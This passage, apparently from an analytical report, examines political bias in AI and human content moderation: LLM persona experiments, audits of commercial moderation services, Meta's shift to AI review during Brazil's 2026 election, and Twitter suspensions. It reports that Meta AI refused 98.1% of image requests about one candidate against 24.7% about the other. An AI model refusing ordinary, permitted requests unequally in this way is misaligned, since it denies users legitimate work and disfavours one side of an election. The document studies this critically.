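| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
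| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

In the larger Llama, left-wing and right-wing personas were each more likely to recognise abuse of their own side. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern more weakly. The smaller Llama did not show it, because its left-wing personas flagged more abuse of every group, including conservatives. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce partisan loyalties more fully. That is plausible, but three text models from two companies are too few to establish it.

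The experiment shows that a persona can change a model's verdicts, but ideology alone may not have caused the change. The researchers chose personas by how the models answered a questionnaire, so the left-wing and right-wing ones may also have differed in occupation or temperament. Because every post about a political group was abusive, the test could not measure whether right-wing personas also flagged harmless criticism of Republicans, or left-wing ones harmless criticism of Democrats. Flagging such criticism on a platform would silence more ordinary political argument.

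### A broader test in 2026

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They gave the models explicit political roles, such as a Marxist or a believer in free markets, which makes it easier to attribute a change to ideology. They used 300 combinations of wording and other details for each model and role, so that the result would not depend on one particular phrasing.

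The roles greatly changed scores on the political questionnaire. Its economic scale runs from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). One mid-sized Gemma model scored −2.7 without a role, +6.9 in the free-market role and −7.4 in the Marxist role.

Political roles had a much smaller effect on how the models judged hate speech. The models judged 13,320 texts about women, Muslims, white people and seven other groups, and half of the texts were hateful. The roles typically moved a model's average estimate of whether a text was hateful by 0.13 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording the instruction moved it by 0.06 to 0.10 in all but the smallest model, where the shift was 0.22. Debevc and colleagues call the effect of the roles modest compared with the effects of model size and target group.

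The results of the two experiments are compatible. A shift of 0.1 could still matter for a post near the threshold, for example by raising its score from 0.75 to 0.85 when the threshold is 0.8. The measure also averages across all ten groups, so it might not change if a role raised the scores for attacks on Christians and lowered them for attacks on Muslims. The ten groups did not include political parties or ideologies, the targets on which Civelli and colleagues found the clearest split.

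Without an assigned role, the larger models gave mildly left-wing and libertarian answers to the questionnaire, as many earlier studies had found. But Debevc and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model's position on the questionnaire predicts its mistakes about particular groups. The largest Gemma model caught 96% of the hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, 68% against men and 59% against women. A simple left-wing bias would not explain why the figure for women was the lowest. However, the texts differed between groups, and those about women may have been subtler.

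### Finished products

A company that rents a moderation service usually cannot examine the service's training text or annotators. Outsiders can send the service the same sentence about different groups and compare the scores. This can show that the service treats groups unequally, but not why.

In January 2023, Rozado tested OpenAI's moderation system by combining 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates, which made 6,764 negative sentences about each demographic and political group. The system scored the same insults as more hateful when they were aimed at women rather than men, liberals rather than conservatives, and Democrats rather than Republicans. Group identity explained about 8% of the variation in scores in the comparison of women and men, 7% for liberals and conservatives, and 2% for Democrats and Republicans.

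Rozado concluded that the system mostly protected the groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. The highest scores, for insults to disabled, Black and gay people, fit that conclusion. But the system gave fairly little protection to poor people and the elderly, and it scored insults to "right-wing people" slightly higher than insults to "leftists". Supporters of both parties were near the bottom of the list. The gap between the parties is still hard to justify, because hate speech rules don't usually protect members of only one party. OpenAI has since replaced the system, so these figures apply only to the old one.

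*Lost in Moderation* used more than five million queries to compare five commercial services in 2024. The table shows their errors on 50,000 human-written comments, half of them hateful.

| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |

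Google and Perspective made opposite kinds of mistakes, although Perspective comes from a Google subsidiary and their developers presumably did not have opposite politics. According to the study, poor thresholds may have caused some of the errors, because several services were better at ranking comments by hatefulness than at deciding which to flag.

Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in a machine-written collection that expressed prejudice without slurs. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, although half were harmless. The services also treated a group's name as evidence of hate, and wrongly flagged counterspeech and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. These errors most affect minorities and their supporters, who write about those groups most often.

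Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, covered more groups and more kinds of model. They generated over 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups by inserting each group's name into the same templates. For example, a hateful sentence began with "All" or "Some", named a group, insulted it and sometimes added a call to act against it. They sent the sentences to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

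The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's service. The systems disagreed most about groups based on education, class and special interests, and least about sexual orientation, race and gender. One would expect this pattern if all the developers had learned from similar lists of protected groups but had no shared rule for other groups.

Mistral's and OpenAI's services also scored praise differently. Mistral's gave positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. Mistral's service seems to have reacted to the group and OpenAI's to the sentiment. Mistral's scores would suit a platform that bans praise of hate groups, while OpenAI's would suit one that bans only attacks on people.

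### One insult, two groups, two systems

Suppose one user writes "All Christians are" followed by an insult, and another writes the same sentence about "woke people". Fasching and Lelkes published average scores for each group, and the table uses these averages in place of scores for the individual sentences. Both services return a score as well as a verdict, so a platform can set its own threshold.

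| | Mistral, Christians | Mistral, "woke people" | OpenAI, Christians | OpenAI, "woke people" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| Service's own threshold (Mistral 0.629, OpenAI 0.40) | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Threshold of 0.80 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Left up |
| Threshold of 0.95 | Flagged | Left up | Left up | Left up |

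Fasching and Lelkes inferred the services' own thresholds from the results. At those thresholds, both services flag both sentences and seem even-handed. If a platform sets the threshold at 0.80, OpenAI's service flags the sentence about Christians but not the one about "woke people", while Mistral's still flags both. At 0.95, only Mistral's service treats the groups differently. A critic could therefore choose a threshold that makes either service seem to favour Christians.

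Real sentences would not divide so neatly. OpenAI's scores varied widely from one sentence to the next, so even a separate threshold for OpenAI would miss many insults to "woke people" and flag many others. The two scales may also be calibrated differently.

OpenAI's gap of 0.397 is a bias under some platform rules but not others. Most platforms' hate speech rules protect religion but not political attitudes, so a service that follows them should score the two sentences differently. If a platform's rule protects everyone from insults, OpenAI's service applies it unequally. Mistral's scores for the two sentences were almost equal, but its service gave high scores to nearly every hateful sentence, so the small gap doesn't show that it distinguishes between groups and rates these two the same.

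Fasching and Lelkes asked the general language models for both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which the verdict changed to yes differed between groups. With Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" and around 0.5 for Asians. A platform that acted on the verdicts would therefore treat some groups differently from a platform that used the same model but applied a single score threshold.

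### From the laboratory to live traffic

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to a platform than their size. Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas, such as a Marxist, that no sensible company would give its moderation model. A platform's own instructions would probably have a weaker slant, and its engineers would adjust the threshold afterwards. Raising the threshold would remove most of the effect of a slant that only made the model flag more posts overall, but a single threshold could not remove a difference in how the model treats Democrats and Republicans.

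Like Chala's Amharic posts, the test collections contain far more hate speech than real traffic does. If 100 of 10,000 live posts were hateful and the larger Llama made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, the authoritarian right-wing personas would flag 74 of the hateful posts and about 1,950 harmless ones. The libertarian left-wing personas would flag 84 hateful posts and about 2,350 harmless ones. Switching from the right-wing to the left-wing personas would therefore flag ten more hateful posts and about 400 more harmless ones, so most of the users affected by the switch would have broken no rule. Both groups of personas would probably flag fewer harmless posts if the posts were everyday ones.

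Synthetic sentences leave out the sarcasm, quotations and replies that make moderation difficult. A service may treat two groups equally in "All X are stupid" and unequally in an argument about immigration, or the reverse. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the general models no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to learn the models' own. A platform would supply its policy, which should reduce some of the disagreement between models. Even then, two equally accurate models can disagree by chance, without differing politically.

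These experiments also did not test posts about armed conflict, where the annotators' nationality might matter more than whether they are left-wing or right-wing. The experiment that moved the same petition between Beijing and Washington comes closest to testing a national viewpoint, but it measured whether models would help with a request, not how they would moderate a post. Complaints about Meta AI's unequal refusals during Brazil's 2026 election also concern help with requests. A direct test could swap the two sides in posts about Gaza or Ukraine and ask models and annotators from several countries to apply the same written policy.

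### Detailed policies and mixed panels

A more detailed policy leaves annotators less room for opinion, and Sap and colleagues think that detailed definitions may reduce political differences between annotators. But they note that classifiers' bias against African American English persists in some datasets whose annotators worked from such definitions. They also note that earlier research found considerable disagreement even when annotators had a definition. Similarly, Qwen3Guard flagged ordinary Taiwanese discussion despite its narrow written definition of political sensitivity.

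A detailed policy also shifts the political choice to whoever writes it. Meta's rule on boycotts of Arab stores was precise enough for annotators of any politics to apply in the same way, but Nadim Nashif objected to the rule itself. With a language model, the wording of each added sentence can also change the results. Debevc and colleagues found that wording alone could matter about as much as a political role.

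Mixed panels of annotators keep political disagreement visible, but someone still has to choose the mix. Suppose liberals label a certain kind of post a violation 80% of the time and conservatives 50% of the time, and the majority of three annotators decides. Three liberals would label 90% of such posts as violations, two liberals and a conservative 80%, one liberal and two conservatives 65%, and three conservatives 50%. The mixed panels avoid the extremes, but replacing one of the two liberals with a conservative still changes the label on 15% of the posts.

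When Feng and colleagues combined models with different politics, accuracy in detecting hate speech rose from 88.8% for the best single model to 90.2%, and accuracy in detecting false news rose from 88.6% to 90.9%. Part of the gain may be unrelated to politics, because combining several models often improves accuracy. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to compare the mixed group with an equally large group of models that shared the same politics.

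Civelli and colleagues found that the larger Llama's left-wing personas caught 9 percentage points more of the abuse against Democrats than of the abuse against Republicans, while its right-wing personas caught 19 points more of the abuse against Republicans. As a rough estimate from their figures, a platform that assigned each post at random to a left-wing or right-wing persona would catch 57% of the abuse against Democrats and 62% of the abuse against Republicans, narrowing the gap to 5 points.

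Random assignment would reduce the bias in the totals but make individual decisions more arbitrary, since whether a post stayed up could depend on which persona judged it. A platform could instead have both personas judge each post and send the ones they disagree on to a human reviewer. That would double the computation, and the review queue would fill with political posts, which the reviewers are also likely to disagree on.

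## Brazil's 2026 election: unequal results and the question of intent

Meta gave language models much of its content review work in 2026, while researchers were still testing how such models treat opposing political parties. That October, in the last weeks of Brazil's presidential election, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused the company of hindering him and helping his opponent. A court then obtained Meta's figures on how its chatbot had treated the two candidates. Several other faults had little to do with moderation.

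### Meta's move to language models

In March, Meta (2026) announced it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would rely less on outside contractors, which had included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The written rules would stay the same. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

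In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Scams are rarely a matter of political dispute, so these results are weak evidence of how well the systems classify satire or an angry post about a candidate.

Meta made the change faster than its announcement suggested. By June, AI did half of the review work, and Meta planned to raise AI's share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the shift of that first half to 2025, which would mean Meta had replaced much of the human work before it announced the plan. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the models learned partly from reviewers'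 past decisions on appeals, and Meta told staff to replace Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta wanted the savings, worth billions of dollars, to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the aim was better quality.

Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people on average and find 10% more violations. Average errors can fall even when errors increase for some users. Suppose that human reviewers make 1,000 errors, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in all others. If the models make 720 errors in the first group (20% fewer) and 150 in the second (50% more), the total falls by 13%, to 870. Meta's statement gives no breakdown by language or subject.

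Meta also cut the staff who might notice such a decline. The 8,000 job cuts it announced in May included people on its integrity teams, as APC notes. An internal plan had envisaged shrinking many teams across the company by 60%, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

In November, employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now moderating the platforms. Accounts differ on how much these teams shrank. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some lost half or two-thirds of their staff, while Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that some still had half or two-thirds. The employees said the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder to reach someone who could correct a mistake. Meta replied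 that everyone is subject to the same rules and called claims of politically motivated enforcement "baseless".

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. The rise could be due to more mistakes by the new systems or to more users learning that the group collects such cases. The count doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong or whether AI made them.

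### The complaint and the court's order

Lula faced Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in the runoff of 25 October. By 11 October, Lula's campaign had accused Meta of limiting the reach of Lula's posts and boosting Flávio's. León (2026) reports in *Meta alega problemas técnicos para menor alcance de Lula nas redes* that Meta blamed technical problems for the lower reach and called the accusation of favouritism false.

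Lula's party said some of his posts had no share button and some of his stories had no sound or played too fast, according to Reuters' *Meta employees said Lula’s accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (2026). On 14 October the campaign petitioned Brazil's highest electoral court, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE). The campaign's lawyers accused Meta of "algorithmic selectivity" and of being aligned with President Trump, according to Agência Brasil's *Campanha de Lula vai ao TSE após IA da Meta restringir buscas* (2026). Meta had loosened its hate speech rules days before Trump took office, which makes the suspicion understandable but is not evidence of what Meta did in Brazil.

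The next day Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze, who was in charge of the case, ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay R$500,000 (about $100,000) a day. He also gave it 24 hours to investigate 255 Instagram profiles suspected of using AI to promote Flávio and attack Lula, according to Meio News' *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta apurar 255 perfis de IA* (2026). The full court endorsed his orders.

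On 16 October the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that restrictions had harmed Lula's accounts and that Instagram had recommended Flávio's profile and WhatsApp channel. A week later the newsletter CTRL+Z published more internal records, described in Dias (2026), *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula*.

### The faults one by one

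The campaign presented the faults as one pattern, but they arose in different parts of Meta's platforms.

| Fault | Part of the platform | What is known about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictions on the campaign's advertising account | Moderation of advertisers | Meta applied them in error, according to the court |
| Ads stopped for an hour | Ad delivery | A technical fault, according to Meta |
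| Lula's profile missing from searches for "Lula" | Search | A rule that required five matching characters |
| Flávio's profile and WhatsApp channel recommended | Recommendations | Not explained |
| Lula's videos cut to six seconds when shared | Display | Not explained |
| Comments on Lula's posts missing | Display | Faults in the ordering and pinning of comments, and an unexplained filter |
| Wrong view counts | Measurement | A technical fault, according to Meta |
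| Requests for images of Lula refused | Meta AI, the company's chatbot | Meta did not fully disclose its filters |

The advertising restrictions most resemble the moderation decisions in the earlier cases. They also impeded the paid promotion of Lula's posts on Instagram, according to Brasil de Fato's *Meta reconhece, em mensagens internas, prejuízo a Lula* (2026). A wrongful restriction harms a campaign far more in the last two weeks than months earlier, because the campaign cannot make up the lost days after the vote. The threshold formula would therefore justify requiring more certainty, or a human check, as the vote approaches. Meta promised the court something similar. Until the runoff, it would review any automatic restriction on either candidate's advertising accounts within two hours (Macia, 2026, *Meta presta informações ao TSE e nega descumprimento de decisão*).

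The search fault is the clearest example of a neutral rule having an unequal effect. Between 6 and 10 October, Meta found that Instagram's search would locate a candidate's account only if at least five characters matched. "Lula" has four characters, while "Flávio" has six and "Bolsonaro" has nine, so the rule affected Lula but not Flávio Bolsonaro.

Meta may have introduced the rule to obey the law. A 2024 resolution requires platforms to exclude candidates' official accounts from their recommendations, and with a five-character minimum, an account would appear only to people who had clearly asked for it. Meta said that it doesn't recommend candidates' accounts in search, to comply with electoral rules, and that its search tools favour nobody. But the records Dias describes don't include a reason for choosing five characters.

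The fault is good evidence of carelessness, because an engineer who searched for the president's name would have noticed it within seconds. Someone who wanted to hide Lula secretly would also be unlikely to choose a method that any user could detect. Paul Walsh, an online security consultant, thought it looked like deliberate interference. He argued that a company able to target advertisements at runners in one postcode should be able to find the president by name.

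Meta's response is better evidence of intent than the rule itself. It updated the search on 10 October, and employees later told Folha that the problem was solved. On 20 October another employee reported it again, and CTRL+Z's test confirmed that a search for "Lula" still did not return his profile. By then Meta had known for at least ten days that its search was failing one candidate. An employee told CTRL+Z that the company had not treated the problems urgently enough. Staff also knew that the faults violated electoral law and worried about penalties. Their concern fits neglect better than a shared plan to help Flávio, though a few people may have been content to leave the faults alone.

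The display faults are harder to interpret. On 16 October, Meta recorded that Lula's videos lasted only six seconds when users shared them in Instagram stories. The fault was gone when CTRL+Z tested for it, but nobody had explained it. Meta also dealt with two faults affecting comments on his posts. Meta could not explain a "custom filter" on the account, which hides comments containing chosen words or written by chosen users. The account's managers can set such a filter, so Lula's team might have set this one.

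An internal report of 19 October listed at least six open high-priority problems with Lula's account, and CTRL+Z reports that the faults it found did not affect Flávio's. If six independent faults were each equally likely to affect either candidate, all six would affect the same candidate about 3% of the time. But the faults may not have been independent, since one wrong setting on an account can cause several problems. Lula's campaign had also complained loudly, so Meta's staff had more reason to look for faults on his account. The pattern justifies an investigation but is too weak to show intent.

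### Meta's denial and the 70% figure

On 16 October, Meta admitted faults affecting Lula's accounts but denied favouring Flávio or interfering in the election (Abrão, 2026, *Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições*). It said that about 70% of the measures on those accounts had followed court orders (Morales, 2026, *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*).

If Brazilian court orders did account for 70% of the restrictions on Lula's accounts, Meta had little choice about most of them. The other 30% still need an explanation, and the 70% figure is hard to assess without the same data for Flávio. For example, if Lula's accounts had faced 100 measures and Flávio's 20, and court orders explained 70% in both cases, Meta would have acted on its own 30 times against Lula and six times against Flávio. Even that difference could be fair if Lula's accounts had broken more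 rules.

Bellizze could not check the claim at first because Meta's filing did not separate court-ordered removals from those the company had decided on itself. Some documents were in a foreign language, and some records used Pacific time. He gave Meta another 24 hours and doubled the potential fine to R$1 million a day.

*Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais* (Pontes, 2026) reports that Meta, in its new filing on the night of 19 October, said it treated the two campaigns' content equally and attached a technical note describing how. Meta also explained a side effect of the rule on recommendations. Instagram stores a joint post by a candidate and a supporter as a single item, so Meta cannot recommend it from the supporter's profile without also recommending it from the candidate's. Meta therefore recommended none of these posts. This rule too could hurt one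 side more, if its candidate published more joint posts, but the court accepted it because Meta applied it identically to both campaigns.

Other complaints were that Meta had removed too little. *Meta lucrou com propaganda eleitoral irregular e restringiu perfis pró-Lula, diz dossiê* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a dossier of complaints, compiled before the runoff, that describes both irregular election advertisements Meta had accepted and progressive content it had blocked. In Brazil, only registered candidates and political groups may buy election advertisements. Meta told the court that it now used the TSE's data to limit political advertising to these buyers. Like Human Rights Watch's collection on Gaza, the dossier cannot show how often Meta made mistakes about each side.

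### The requests that Meta AI refused

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment comes from image requests. *IA da Meta favorece campanha de Flávio Bolsonaro* (Panho, 2026) reported on 14 October that Meta AI would produce campaign art with Flávio's name and ballot number but not with Lula's. The technology site Olhar Digital found the same difference in its own tests (Figueiredo, 2026, *Meta AI apresenta resultados diferentes em pedidos com Lula e Flávio*). After Meta responded to the site's questions, the tool would no longer make Flávio's image either.

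Before the correction, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other, according to Meta's data in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the case in which the court ruled on 10 November. The summary of the ruling names neither candidate, but the higher rate almost certainly applies to Lula, because both news outlets found that the tool refused requests about him and answered requests about his opponent.

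Meta AI fulfilled 75.3% of requests about one man and 1.9% of requests about the other, so a user asking about the first was about 40 times as likely to get a result.

Even if users asked for more abusive images of Lula, that could hardly explain the difference. If the tool refused every abusive request and 10% of harmless ones for both candidates, about 98% of the requests about Lula would have had to be abusive to produce the two rates, compared with only 16% of those about the other candidate. The journalists also got different results when they asked for similar campaign art for both men.

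The law does not explain the difference either. A 2026 resolution bars AI systems from recommending candidates, expressing a preference between them, or favouring or disfavouring anyone in an election, according to TSE guidance. A cautious company might respond by refusing nearly all requests about any candidate. The filter was meant to satisfy the rule but may have broken it, because refusing almost all requests about one candidate and a quarter of those about the other is a kind of disfavour.

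Several causes remain possible. Meta may already have blocked images of heads of state, which would have covered the sitting president but not a senator. A filter based on names might have recognised the single word "Lula" more reliably than the various ways of writing "Flávio Bolsonaro". Somebody could also have left Flávio out deliberately. A record of who added each name to the filter, when and at whose request, if one exists, would distinguish between these explanations. The court asked Meta for technical information about the filters, but Meta supplied only part of it.

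Meta reduced the inequality by refusing more requests about Flávio. The court had ordered it only to apply the same criterion to both candidates, and a tool that refused 98% of requests about each would treat them equally. Voters would lose a way to make campaign images for either man, but they could still publish images made elsewhere.

### The ruling of 10 November

The TSE ruled after the election was over, but the judges decided that the case still mattered because Meta's compliance with their 17 orders was in dispute. Some orders, for example, barred Meta from reducing the reach of either candidate's content without a legal basis or a reason in its existing rules. Others required Meta to deliver the promotion that Lula's campaign had paid for but not received, or to submit reports that would let the court check its compliance with the other orders.

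| How far Meta complied | Main orders |
| --- | --- |
| Fully | Limit the ban on recommendations to official profiles; lift the restrictions on the campaign's advertising account; deliver the missing promotion; check the labels on 1,204 posts |
| Late | Suspend advertisements from unauthorised buyers; investigate the 255 profiles; provide information on other people's accounts |
| In part | Stop unjustified reductions in reach; have people review advertising restrictions; apply one criterion in Meta AI; fix the labelling of AI-generated content; supply technical data |
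| Not at all | Report within 48 hours what it had actually done |

The order on reach concerned the campaign's main accusation, for which there was still little evidence. Meta supported its claim of equal treatment with general declarations, which the court considered insufficient. A proper test would compare how many people saw each candidate's posts, relative to his followers, before and after a suspected restriction. The court had asked for data on reach over time, but Meta provided only some of the technical information.

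Three days before the runoff, electoral prosecutors had asked for a fine, citing problems with both the distribution of political content and the AI tool, according to Fontes (2026), *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE*. The judges unanimously set the fine at R$7.5 million. It covered three days at R$500,000, from 17 to 19 October, and six days at R$1 million, from 20 to 25 October, according to Alves (2026), *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões*. In some cases, Meta had replaced the court's deadlines with its own.

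The total is about $1.5 million, or four minutes of Meta's revenue at its 2025 level. On financial grounds alone, Meta could have ignored the orders. Taiwan's fines for scam advertisements changed the company's behaviour because they would have exceeded its profits there. The Brazilian judges considered their fine adequate and not disproportionate to Meta's means.

Flávio Bolsonaro, who had joined the case as an interested third party, asked the court to clarify a procedural decision. His objections appear to have concerned which requests the court would consider and whether Meta had to report on each candidate separately. The judges rejected them because someone who joins a case late has to accept it as it stands. Without separate reports, the candidates could not have been compared, and the two refusal rates might never have become public.

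### Why the court made no finding on intent

The judges fined Meta for delay, incomplete compliance and a lack of transparency. They stated that the fine did not depend on whether Meta had meant to help a candidate. To find such intent, they would have needed robust proof, which they could not obtain in this kind of case. Under Brazil's fast procedure for complaints about election propaganda, the complainant has to present the evidence at the start and the court does not appoint technical experts. The judges relied on documents, some confidential, that came largely from Meta.

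They therefore did not determine whether Meta had favoured Flávio. The TSE was independent of Meta, unlike the consultancy BSR, which Meta paid for its review. But the TSE had only weeks and no way to inspect Meta's systems.

A police investigation that began on the day of the ruling may go further. Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino ordered Brazil's Federal Police to investigate suspected foreign interference in the election, including possible manipulation of algorithms, by Meta among others, to help or harm candidates. Dino was Lula's justice minister before he joined the court, so Flávio Bolsonaro's supporters may doubt his neutrality. This makes documentary evidence especially important.

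The most useful documents would be records showing who approved the five-character rule and the image filter, and whether anyone had warned them about the effect on Lula. Investigators could also compare how quickly Meta fixed similar faults on other politicians' accounts. The delay would look normal for a company that had cut its staff if search results usually took ten days to repair, but it would be much harder to explain if everyone else's were fixed in an hour.

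## Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election: unequal results from a neutral rule

Account suspensions are harder to compare than Meta AI's refusals in Brazil. Journalists had asked Meta AI for the same campaign art for both candidates, but the owners of suspended accounts may have behaved differently. American conservatives have long complained that platforms suspend them more often than liberals. This was true on Twitter (now X) after the 2020 presidential election, and a study published in Nature in October 2024 examined whether this meant Twitter was biased.

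### The suspended accounts

Mosleh and colleagues identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them. Half had shared #Trump2020 at least once, and half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded what these users had posted in the month before the election, then checked in July 2021 which accounts Twitter had suspended. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports that Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the users who shared the Trump hashtag (about 880 accounts) and 4.5% of those who shared the Biden hashtag (about 200). The gap of about 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so chance in sampling cannot explain it.

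Users of the Trump hashtag had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites as users of the Biden hashtag. To judge quality, the researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news categories. Given the difference in sharing, the researchers expect that even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would suspend more conservatives than liberals.

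Suppose, as an invented example, that every link to a low-quality site carries a 1% risk of suspension, whoever posts it. A user who shares five such links has a 4.9% chance of being suspended, and one who shares 20 has an 18.2% chance. A rule that ignores politics can therefore produce a gap of this size. The resemblance to Twitter's real rates is not evidence about its rules, because different invented figures would give different rates.

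The researchers do not know why Twitter suspended each account. The nine months they studied included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Twitter may have suspended some users for inciting violence or running fake accounts. People who shared links to unreliable sites may also have broken those rules more often. Twitter could also have applied a neutral rule to most users while treating borderline conservatives more harshly. Comparing Trump and Biden supporters who had shared the same number of unreliable links would test this better, though the two groups might still differ in unmeasured ways.

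The study shows that the difference in suspensions does not by itself prove bias, though Mosleh accepts that the study does not rule bias out. People who post election hashtags are also not representative of other Americans. David Rand, another of the researchers, said the basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often.

### Whose definition of misinformation?

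Users of the Trump hashtag shared far more links to low-quality sites even when ordinary Americans rated the sites instead of fact-checkers, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*. The researchers collected ratings from 970 people, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, because if fact-checkers lean left, they might distrust conservative sites for their opinions, and a count of links to "low-quality" sites would then measure conservatism. The result also held when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

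The balanced panel gave relatively high ratings to some right-leaning outlets, such as the New York Post and the Daily Mail, as well as to the New York Times. Its lowest ratings went to sites such as Before It's News. The researchers found a similar link between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 2016 to 2023 and included data from 16 countries. Conservatives may have seen more misinformation because conservative politicians and commentators were sharing more of it at the time, so the link does not mean that conservatives are naturally more gullible.

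The reply largely answers the charge that the raters were biased, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Republicans may agree that a site is untrustworthy without agreeing that Twitter should suspend people who link to it. A platform that prioritizes false news will suspend a different mix of users from one that prioritizes insults. The panel also rated whole sites, so a link to an accurate article on a low-rated site counted against the user. False claims without a link did not count.

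### Community Notes

Most social media posts contain no link. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined individual posts instead, using X's Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write corrections to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note under the post only if other volunteers who usually disagree with one another vote it helpful, so neither party's supporters can easily get a note published by themselves.

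The researchers collected the English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the person followed and used a language model to settle unclear cases.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes proposed | About 131,100 | About 87,200 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 |
| Share of proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |

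Republicans' posts therefore received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. The ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method, when the researchers used only one of their two ways of inferring party from the accounts people followed. The imbalance was largest on health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest on the economy, where they had written 64%.

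The vote matters because people propose many notes out of partisanship. Volunteers proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 passed. A larger share of notes passed on Republicans' posts than on Democrats' posts, the opposite of what one would expect if Democratic volunteers had been attacking Republicans with weak notes. Democrats had also written more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts on X, even after Elon Musk bought the company and the Republican share grew.

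However, volunteers can only vote on notes that somebody has written, so a misleading post isn't counted if no volunteer writes a note on it. *Request a Note* (2025) examined 98,685 posts that ordinary users had asked volunteers to correct. Users more often requested notes on posts by Democrats, while volunteers more often wrote them on posts by Republicans. The volunteers also tended to choose the more misleading posts, which may explain some of this difference. But the exact ratio of 2.3 probably depends partly on what volunteers notice and want to correct.

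The Community Notes study covers a later period and a different kind of enforcement, so it cannot explain the suspensions of 2020 and 2021. It is better evidence on whether professional fact-checkers were biased against Republicans, as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both claimed when they stopped using them. Even when users with opposing views had to agree on corrections, most of the corrections were to posts by Republicans.

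### One threshold, two base rates

The same reasoning applies to a classifier. Suppose that supporters of party A and supporters of party B each write 10,000 posts in total, and that 500 of A's and 2,000 of B's break a rule against false claims about elections. The platform uses one threshold for everyone. In both groups, the classifier catches 80% of the violations and wrongly removes 2% of the permitted posts.

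The platform removes 590 of the 10,000 posts by party A's supporters (5.9%) and 1,760 of the 10,000 by party B's (17.6%), even though a post that follows the rules is equally likely to stay up whichever party its author supports.

Suppose that 1,000 of B's 2,000 violations say that postal voting invites fraud. The labelling policy counts this as a false claim, but another reasonable policy might treat it as an opinion about how to run elections. The platform adopts the second policy, relabels its examples and trains a new classifier with the same error rates as the old one.

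| | Party A, either policy | Party B, first policy | Party B, second policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations in 10,000 posts | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations removed (80%) | 400 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Permitted posts removed (2%) | 190 | 160 | 180 |
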